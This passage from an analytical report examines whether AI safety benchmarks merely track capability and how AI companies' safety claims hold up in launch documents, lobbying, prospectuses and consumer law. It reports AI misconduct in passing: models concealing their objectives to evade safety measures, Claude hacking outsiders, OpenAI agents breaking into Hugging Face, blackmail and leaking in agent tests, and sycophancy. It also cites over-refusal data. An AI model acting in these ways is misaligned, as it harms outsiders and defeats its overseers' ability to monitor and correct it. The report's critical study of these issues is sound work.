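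### A five-model example

When there are no ties, the formula for Spearman's correlation is:

ρ = 1 – 6Σd² / (n(n² – 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. In this invented example, rank 1 is the lowest and rank 5 the highest:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test X | d² for X | Rank on test Y | d² for Y |
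|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **B** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| **D** | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **E** | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Sum** | | | 2 | | 14 |

With five models, n(n² – 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so the correlation is 1 – 12/120 = 0.9 for test X and 1 – 84/120 = 0.3 for test Y.

Suppose a company replaces model A with model C. On test X, C ranks exactly where its general ability would predict. The company can say that C scores higher than A, but it needs more evidence to credit its safety work, such as a lower score for the same model without the new safety training. On test Y, C beats two more capable models, which is better evidence that something other than general ability helped. That result still doesn't show that C will cause less harm, because test Y may not measure anything important.

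Five models are also too few to show much. If the safety ranks were random, the correlation would be at least 0.9 in 5 of the 120 possible orders and at least 0.3 in 41 of them, about a third.

### Which safety tests follow ability

To judge what counts as high, Ren and colleagues compared the ability tests with one another and found an average correlation of 0.68 among chat models. A safety test with a correlation near that level ranks models much as another ability test would. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

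| Test | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **QuALITY** | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| **ETHICS** | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| **TruthfulQA** (multiple choice) | Picks the truth over a common myth | 0.81 |
| **MT-Bench** | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| **BBQ** (clear questions) | Finds the answer when the text contains it | 0.77 |
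| **Discrim-Eval** | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| **Three jailbreak tests** | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | –0.28 to –0.43 |
| **BBQ** (ambiguous questions) | Avoids guessing from stereotypes | –0.37 |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | About –0.5 |
| **Sycophancy** | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | –0.67 |
| **WMDP** | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or hacking | –0.81 to –0.88 |

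"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety tests it examined were closely tied to models' general ability. On some other tests, more capable models tended to do worse. For example, they flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

A test's name doesn't reliably show which group it belongs in. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI measures how it behaves when wrongdoing is rewarded. A model could score well on ETHICS and still act unethically. QuALITY measures reading comprehension, but it is on the list because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

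Even the choice of formula can turn a safety score into an ability score. A well-calibrated model is one whose confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score adds the calibration error to an average of p(1 – p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. If one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both have a calibration error of zero. But the first gets a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the second looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on one large test, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

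Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who defended the testing of Grok 4, contributed the idea for the study and had co-written several of the tests. These include ETHICS, which did poorly, and MACHIAVELLI, which did well, so the results don't simply favour the group's own work.

### What later studies found

The 2024 figures describe models that are now old and weak, and the main analysis included none from OpenAI or Anthropic. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined a broader question, whether tests that claim to measure the same thing rank models alike. It covered 53 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The study collected 17 capability tests and 39 safety tests, grouped them by what they claim to measure, and dropped eight that had technical problems or no longer separated the models well.

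Capability tests mostly agreed with one another, and reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. Safety tests with the same label often disagreed, which is unsurprising given how much the meaning of "safety" has widened. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with others in their own group, which supports the 2024 finding. But their correlations with capability tests were on average only 0.04 higher than their correlations with other kinds of safety test. Both patterns held when Desai and colleagues looked only at models released since October 2024.

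Research on AI agents suggests that some safety properties are largely separate from ability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave up to 22 models agent-safety tests, including AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent will go to carry out a harmful task. After they adjusted for the models' general knowledge, the AgentHarm ranking still correlated at 0.72 with the ranking on a separate jailbreak test. The margin of error is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but the result suggests that willingness to help with harmful requests is a trait that both tests can detect. More knowledgeable models did worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information.

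*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, likewise concludes that safety and capability only partly improve together. It found that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. A company that has done such training should therefore be able to find a test on which the training makes a visible difference.

### What a correlation leaves open

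A safety property can matter even if it improves with ability. A patient who gets a correct answer about a drug is better off, whatever made the model more accurate. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. They mainly argue that safety researchers can do more good by working on problems that won't shrink as models grow. That is sensible advice for choosing research projects, but it is no reason to stop checking whether models tell the truth. A company can honestly say that its new model makes fewer mistakes, but it is safety-washing if it presents this as a result of safety research or as evidence that the model is less dangerous overall.

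A correlation across many models also can't show how a particular lab improved a particular model. The lab may have raised its TruthfulQA score through honesty training, and it could show this by testing the same model with and without that training. Ren and colleagues doubt that the practice of making such comparisons would last. Researchers studying how well models recognise corrupted images once used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them.

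The correlation can change greatly with the choice of models. In R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, a model reads records of what agents did and identifies the unsafe ones. Its specificity score is the share of harmless records that the model correctly labels safe. This score's correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.85 among the first nine models but 0.16 among 20. The researchers also thought they had found a trade-off between specificity and AgentHarm, with a correlation of –0.64 among seven models, but it disappeared (0.02) among 18. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

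Ren and colleagues used more models than that, and say their analysis is much the same for base and chat models. The broad pattern holds for both, but some tests differ. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation with ability was 0.31 for base models and –0.37 for chat models. A company could exploit such differences by choosing whichever set of models made its preferred test look independent of ability.

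A low correlation with capabilities does not make a safety test valid. A test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. R-Judge's specificity score, a more realistic example, was only weakly related to knowledge among 20 models, but a monitor that approved every record, however dangerous, would get a perfect score on it.

The way researchers mark a test can also hide its correlation with capabilities. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA instead of choosing from a list, the capabilities correlation among chat models fell from 0.81 to 0.33. But "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer, and when answers also had to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73. Desai and colleagues examined how similarly pairs of tests ranked models. Whether both tests used an AI model to mark free-form answers predicted this similarity better than whether both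 claimed to measure the same thing. Some of the low correlations for jailbreak tests may therefore reflect how researchers mark them. Marking can't be the whole explanation, because AI models also mark MT-Bench, which has a high correlation.

### Safety scores in launch documents

Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results on BBQ's clear questions as a safety measure in its 2024 report on Gemma, a family of small downloadable models. BBQ included those questions as a reading test to compare with the ambiguous ones. Launch documents still used BBQ two years later. Desai and colleagues checked 11 releases from April 2025 to March 2026 for the tests in their collection. Three reported a bias test, and all three used BBQ's accuracy score. BBQ was the only bias test for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

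One question in the bias test BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning tests was, on average, 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests. This could be partly because bias tests in general correlate weakly with one another. Still, a higher accuracy score for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would mainly show that the model answers such questions better. To claim that the model was less biased, the company would need a measure of whether its mistakes tend to follow stereotypes, such as BBQ's separate bias score.

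xAI chose better tests for Grok 4.1, which it released in November 2025. It reported results on WMDP and on a sycophancy test, and in the 2024 data more capable models did worse on both. If Grok 4.1 beat a weaker predecessor on either test, greater ability would be an unlikely explanation. But a company could also get a good WMDP score by releasing a small, weak model that lacks the hazardous knowledge it tests for. A capable model can score well by refusing to answer. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a thousand WMDP questions, it refused 666, which they counted as wrong answers. Refusing is a real safeguard, but anyone who gets past it can still obtain the knowledge from the model.

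OpenAI's reported improvement in refusals for GPT-6 Astra passes this test fairly well. In the 2024 data, more capable chat models were if anything slightly worse at resisting attempts to get round the rules, so a rise from 59% to 91.5% probably came from deliberate safety work. However, the refusal rate needs to be reported alongside a figure for harmless requests, because Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones (performance on the two kinds of test had a correlation of –0.42). Astra is also much better at hacking than its predecessor, so each harmful request that gets through could do more damage.

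The Astra figures came from OpenAI's own tests. Calculating a capabilities correlation requires scores from many models, so outsiders can't do it for a test that only one company can run. Labs can therefore avoid this check by replacing public safety tests with private ones, even if the private tests are better.

Higher scores don't necessarily mean less harm either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% covered only risks that researchers had already defined, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which ignore how serious each failure is. It suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up about 0.05% of real requests, and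 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up about 5.9%. By this formula, the model would fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in 90,000 conversations and a sexual content request about once in 110. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Self-harm could still be the more urgent problem, because the formula doesn't include severity.

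### What the labs choose to study

If companies favour safety work that also improves their products, their published research should reflect it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in one category:

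| Research area | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| **Better use of human feedback in training** | 39% |
| **Understanding a model's internal workings** | 24% |
| **Reliability on unusual or hostile inputs** | 13% |
| **Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour** | 11% |
| **Power-seeking** | 4% |
| **Honesty** | 4% |
| **Systems that are safe by design** | 3% |
| **Removing dangerous knowledge** | 3% |
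| **Deliberately building small examples of misaligned AI** | 1% |
| **Risks from several AI systems interacting** | 0% |
| **Controlling models that may be misaligned** | 0% |

The paper then considers whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The largest category, training on human feedback, does all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to say something offensive or illegal, and much more helpful. Some of OpenAI's safety staff felt the company had turned this technique to commercial ends, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on tests of whether people prefer a model's answers largely track the model's ability. Research on power-seeking has less commercial appeal, because a model that avoids gaining resources or pursuing goals persistently may be worth less to customers.

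Delaney and colleagues identified three areas that companies had little reason to study: safety by design, small examples of misaligned AI, and interactions between AI systems. They suggested that these might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or academics. This is a reasonable way to direct public funding, but the paper counts are weak evidence about the labs' motives. Work on human feedback could be the most common because it is the most urgent, or because it is easy to publish. Companies may keep other research secret so that attackers or competitors can't use it, and counting papers gives minor and major ones equal weight. Delaney and colleagues also left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, so it couldn't have shown that a lab was studying a topic out of concern about safety.

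The review found no papers on controlling models that may be misaligned, but by late 2026 OpenAI was relying on such controls for its own research models. It adopted many of them after the Hugging Face break-in. This suggests that accidents can give companies an incentive that reputation and regulation had not.

### A questionnaire for researchers

Two years before the correlation study, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a different remedy in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They were worried about "capabilities externalities", increases in general ability that are a side effect of safety research. They recommended that researchers measure their method's effect on both safety and general ability, and claim a safety improvement only if the balance between the two improved. They also designed the X-risk sheet, a 15-question form on existential risk for authors to attach to their papers.

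The first eight questions cover how the work would reduce the risk, and whether its results are fragile or would reduce competitiveness too much for anyone to use them. The next six are about the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors must explain how the work improves safety more than general ability, describe a way it could bring dangerous AI closer, and say whether it advances safety as a result of advancing something else. The last question is for uncertainties.

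One person soon criticized the sheets in the discussion of Scholl's post on safetywashing, comparing them to the safety forms that psychology undergraduates complete before running an experiment. Most students did what they had planned anyway and adjusted the form just before the deadline. The critic cited the sheet for a forecasting paper, which included the argument that better forecasts could help political leaders handle the turbulence caused by AI. The critic had spent about two years building a forecasting platform and had concluded that such work did little for alignment. The critic thought an argument that general could be made for almost any AI paper, so the sheets would push researchers who had nothing to say about safety to claim that their work helped.

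A colleague of Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit the form, but thought they already exploited vagueness and personal influence much more. The forecasting researchers could otherwise have told each funder a different story about safety, but the sheet committed them to a single public explanation that the critic could find and object to. The colleague would require sheets only for conference papers that claimed to be about safety or sought safety funding.

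That limit deals with much of the worry about empty claims, because these authors would be making safety claims anyway, but it leaves open who checks the answers. The colleague hoped that reviewers and funders would challenge them, but a funder who already likes the project may not check them carefully. By 2024, Hendrycks, Mazeika and their *Safetywashing* co-authors had themselves become sceptical of written arguments about whether research helps safety. The paper sets out such arguments for and against several fields, calls them "dubious", and recommends that every new safety test be reported with its measured correlation with capabilities.

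## Safety claims made to investors, customers and the law

Few of the people who act on a company's safety claims look at test scores. Customers read product pages, investors read a share prospectus, and legislators hear from lobbyists. The company wants something different from each group, and some can sue it over a false statement. Comparing what it tells each group is an easy way to check its claims, since much of the material is public.

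### How the warnings change

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He thought a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal was more probable than an evil one. Thezvi quotes this passage from the New Yorker article.

Altman still talked about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, when OpenAI had a popular product. That May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. He also told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models.

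Altman's tone had changed by June 2025, when he published a blog post called "The Gentle Singularity". "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, and the main consequence he described was that "we'll all get better stuff". Farrow and Marantz say he now treated the alignment problem as an inconvenience, comparable to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram. This is a little harsh, because Altman did list solving alignment as the first step, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But someone who read only this post would not guess that he had once expected such a machine to kill everyone. Farrow and Marantz also point out that, under OpenAI's charter, a takeoff was arguably the point at which the company might stop competing with other developers and start working with them.

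People can honestly become less afraid of something as they learn about it over ten years. thezvi thinks Altman played up the risks when that was useful and played them down when it wasn't, but also suspects he stayed candid for longer than was good for business. The change hasn't all been in one direction. By November 2026, Altman and Brockman were proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

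According to the New Yorker article, Altman told US intelligence officials in private in 2017 that the government should give OpenAI billions because China had already begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". When they pressed him for evidence, he said he had heard things. He promised one official he would follow up with evidence but never did. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way.

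Amodei also sounds more or less worried depending on who is listening. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That answer is consistent with believing in a 10% chance, but few viewers would have taken it to mean a number like that.

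After Claude had hacked outsiders, Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration and playing down the possibility that the model had misaligned goals. It later had to correct this account, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, which includes this episode.

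### Supporting regulation and opposing bills

Both companies have publicly called for regulation, but Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI has quietly lobbied against it, including against bills that largely matched what Altman had asked for. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. It argued that the federal government should set such rules. In May 2025, two years after calling for licences, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead.

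A company can support regulation and still think a particular bill is bad, and a single national rule would be easier to follow than fifty state ones. But there was no federal law in 2024, so defeating SB 1047 left the companies with no comparable rule. thezvi also faults OpenAI for subpoenaing nonprofits that had criticised it, including Calvin's organisation, Encode. OpenAI said it was looking for links between its critics and Musk, who was suing it. thezvi's other criticism of OpenAI concerns the funding of Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws and whose main donors include Brockman.

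Anthropic's record is more mixed. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the company's public opposition to SB 1047 with its endorsement a year later of the far weaker SB 53, but omits what happened in between. Anthropic had asked lawmakers to remove a planned state agency from SB 1047, along with most enforcement before any harm occurred. After lawmakers made many of these changes, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei says that Anthropic argued, at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular, for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

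A leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, is harder to defend. It would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin granted that it had good provisions but thought it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, puts the bar at a model poised to kill more than 50 people. Californian law already uses that number to define the catastrophic risks that a company's safety plan must cover, but that is very different from using it to decide when the government may step in.

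Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language. He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas about slowing AI down were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that anyone who circulates a bill is telling legislators what they would settle for. That seems right, since legislators usually bargain down from an industry's proposal. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better, and in November he publicly proposed much stronger legislation.

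### Safety in the share prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. A company must file a prospectus before it first sells shares to the public. It differs from an interview or a blog post because US securities law can require the company to compensate investors for an important error or omission, even an innocent one. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to list anything that might go wrong.

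Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes another admission, that the company might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until afterwards.

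These warnings protect Anthropic from lawsuits, so they are poor evidence of how cautious it is. They are better evidence about the models, because a company has little reason to tell investors that its models hide their aims unless it has seen signs of this.

Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. They can both be right, because about 94 pages of the filing concern threats to the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second kind of prospectus for the public. The existing kind is by law meant for investors, so its narrow focus doesn't show that Anthropic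 was hiding anything. But Anthropic has more to lose by leaving something out of this document than out of any other, and it is addressed to shareholders.

The prospectus also shows how safety can cost a company money. Anthropic had refused terms that would let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation whatever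 the courts decided, and could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by accepting the government's terms, so its refusal is much better evidence of sincerity than any statement about its mission.

Safety is also part of what Anthropic sells. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day of the listing, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, gave a speech at the stock exchange about its "safety-first" culture. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf had said she thought Anthropic changed its safety policy in February to show that it was "open for business", and was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served it. But the speech suggests that the company still valued its reputation for safety.

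The prospectus contains fewer promises that would limit the business. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to have AI build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed. It would accept outside evaluators but slow down only if the whole industry did. The founders, voting with the employees, can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic presents as a safeguard for its mission.

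### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it; using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public; quietly weakening its safety pledges; and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The organisers admitted that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but said that only Anthropic portrays itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to advance its ambitions.

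The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The center's press release that day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), said that it had "joined" a coalition, which did not make its role very clear. Six days later its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said that the center had led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, signed the statement. The campaign should have mentioned these connections because it was about misleading branding, though they don't make the charges false.

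The signatories agree on little else. Soares thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Their range shows that distrust of Anthropic has spread well beyond one faction, but it adds little to the case for the individual charges, because expertise in a field like mathematics doesn't bring special knowledge of a company's lobbying.

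**Self-improvement.** Anthropic's prospectus supports the facts behind this charge, since it presented self-improvement to investors as central to the business. Calvin adds that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and that after the White House accord Anthropic commented "you can't do safety from second place". But Anthropic told investors about both the plan and the danger, so it is more open to the charge of recklessness, or of not acting on its own warnings, than of hiding what it does.

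**Safety branding.** Anthropic uses its reputation for safety in its dealings with investors, customers and the law. The other charges are meant to show that this reputation is undeserved. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.

The center accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its pledges, citing the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The rewrite did weaken the pledge, but not quietly, since Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons.

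The leaked bill is the best evidence that AI companies' lobbying is self-serving, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the best evidence against it. The charge is hard to prove, because a large company may find almost any rule easier to comply with than its smaller competitors do.

Amodei had answered most of this a month earlier, in a long public reply to Calvin. He said much of what critics dislike follows from Anthropic's old strategy of staying at the frontier to raise standards there. He also argued that the safety measures that had cost Anthropic money in the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. His examples included strong filters on biology, the delay to Mythos, the dispute with the Department of War and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. After the listing, a spokesperson repeated to Nolan that Anthropic was trying to get AI companies to compete on safety.

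Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take them in several cases. He concludes that a company can be the best of the available ones and still not be good enough. Much of the argument between Anthropic and its critics is over whether to compare the company with its competitors, as Amodei does, or with what its own warnings would seem to require, as the signatories do. Soares accepts that it may be unclear whether anyone should build a dangerous technology just because they would do it more carefully than others. But he argues that a company that decides to do so must do everything in its power to change the circumstances that forced the choice.

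On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on self-improving AI. The share sale raised over $81 billion, the most in history.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

The signatories could call Anthropic unsafe without proving that it had broken a law. American consumer law asks a narrower question. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the commission (FTC) explained what that means in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). The FTC has to show three things:

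- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people.
- It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would have understood it.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did. The FTC treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material.

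The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was harmed. A true statement can be deceptive if it leaves out a fact that would change how people understand it. State consumer laws are broadly similar, and many let the state seek fines.

The standard excludes puffery, the kind of boast that ordinary customers don't take literally. "We care about safety" is hard to sue over because no document could show it to be false, and a reasonable customer wouldn't choose a product because of it. "We tested this model before release" is a factual claim, and the company should have records showing whether the tests happened. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a lab that advertised tests it hadn't run could not defend itself by running them later.

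Many real statements fall somewhere in between. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Here is how the standard might apply to that remark and to three claims described earlier:

| Claim | What a court could check |
|---|---|
| **"We build for safety at every step"** (OpenAI) | Almost nothing |
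| **"Some of the strongest safeguards in the industry"** (Anthropic) | Whether the company had any basis for the comparison, though the wording leaves it a lot of room |
| **Models undergo safety evaluation before release** (OpenAI, 2024) | Whether the tests took place, and whether customers would assume that the results could delay a launch |
| **Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours** (Anthropic, 2026) | The number of hours, what the testers tried and what they found |

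OpenAI's claim about evaluation shows why omissions matter. A lawyer could argue that the claim was misleading about GPT-4o, because customers would think the model's hurried tests could have stopped the launch. OpenAI could answer that it never said how long the tests took, that staff completed them, and that customers don't choose a chatbot because of a statement prepared for a diplomatic summit.

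A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company can mean it and later change its mind. Consumer law also mainly protects consumers, so the researchers who joined OpenAI because of the compute pledge would have needed another kind of legal claim, since they were employees.

### The state suits and the FTC's inquiry

In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, drawing on an Associated Press report, stresses that the states' claims are untested. He also points out that the states accuse OpenAI of making misleading statements about the product, which is different from claiming that the product is dangerous.

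To win on deception, the states would need to connect any harm ChatGPT did to a child, or the risk of it, to something OpenAI had said or left out; proof of the harm alone would not be enough. Under the usual standard, they could win without proving that any particular child was harmed if parents were likely to be misled about something that mattered to them. Internal records would be the most useful evidence, especially test results or staff warnings that contradicted what the company was telling families at the time. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that its statements were accurate, that it had clearly disclosed the limits of its safeguards, or that the statements were too general for anyone to rely on.

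The FTC's inquiry is at an earlier stage. In mid-October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

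The FTC can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, without first showing that anyone did anything wrong. The inquiry may end without a case. If it ends in a settlement, the companies may pay or change their practices without admitting the allegations, as often happens in consumer cases. The documents could still be valuable because they might show what each company knew about an incident when it described its safeguards to customers.

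Consumer law fits some of these incidents better than others. It is meant to protect people like a parent who chose a chatbot because its maker called it safe for teenagers. But Hugging Face was not misled as a customer when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and few subscribers decide whether to pay for ChatGPT based on how OpenAI contains its unreleased research models.

### When a published framework has legal force

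California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much of what consumer law misses. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks from a developer's models, how it manages them, and whether it is following its framework. Nobody has to show that a consumer relied on the statement. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects a lab that published an honest estimate and turned out to be wrong. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion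 in its share sale, so publicity and the release of internal documents would probably worry a company more than the fine.

Fortune reported in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, that the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, because the wording was ambiguous and it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The accusation is not a legal finding. It does show that compliance can depend on how a company words its framework, because SB 53 requires a company to follow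 its own safety framework but leaves most of the content to the company.

If a detailed safety commitment can lead to a fine and a vague one can't, companies have a reason to promise less, and their lawyers will recommend the vague one. Something similar happened with privacy policies. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has brought cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, and critics have long complained that many policies now reserve the right to do almost anything.

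Anthropic may already have responded in this way. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin says it was the first company to create a weaker alternative like this, and that the document contains no binding rules for models used inside the company. Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. A company might reasonably want to keep experimenting with ambitious rules without risking a fine each time it misses one. But the public hears mostly about the more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy, which the state may be unable to enforce.

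If liability discourages companies from making safety promises, less is lost when they never intended to keep them. People who relied on those promises are better off knowing that. Liability does more damage if it also discourages labs from making promises they would have kept or from publishing their mistakes. For example, OpenAI's account of why it released the flattering version of GPT-4o was useful to outsiders, but a cautious lawyer might have advised against writing it.

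Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying more of what a framework must contain, such as a minimum time for testing or a rule for models used by staff. A company could not then lower its legal risk by leaving those parts out. Lawmakers could also protect honest admissions, as SB 53's good-faith exception partly does. But fixed requirements go out of date, and in AI they might do so within months.

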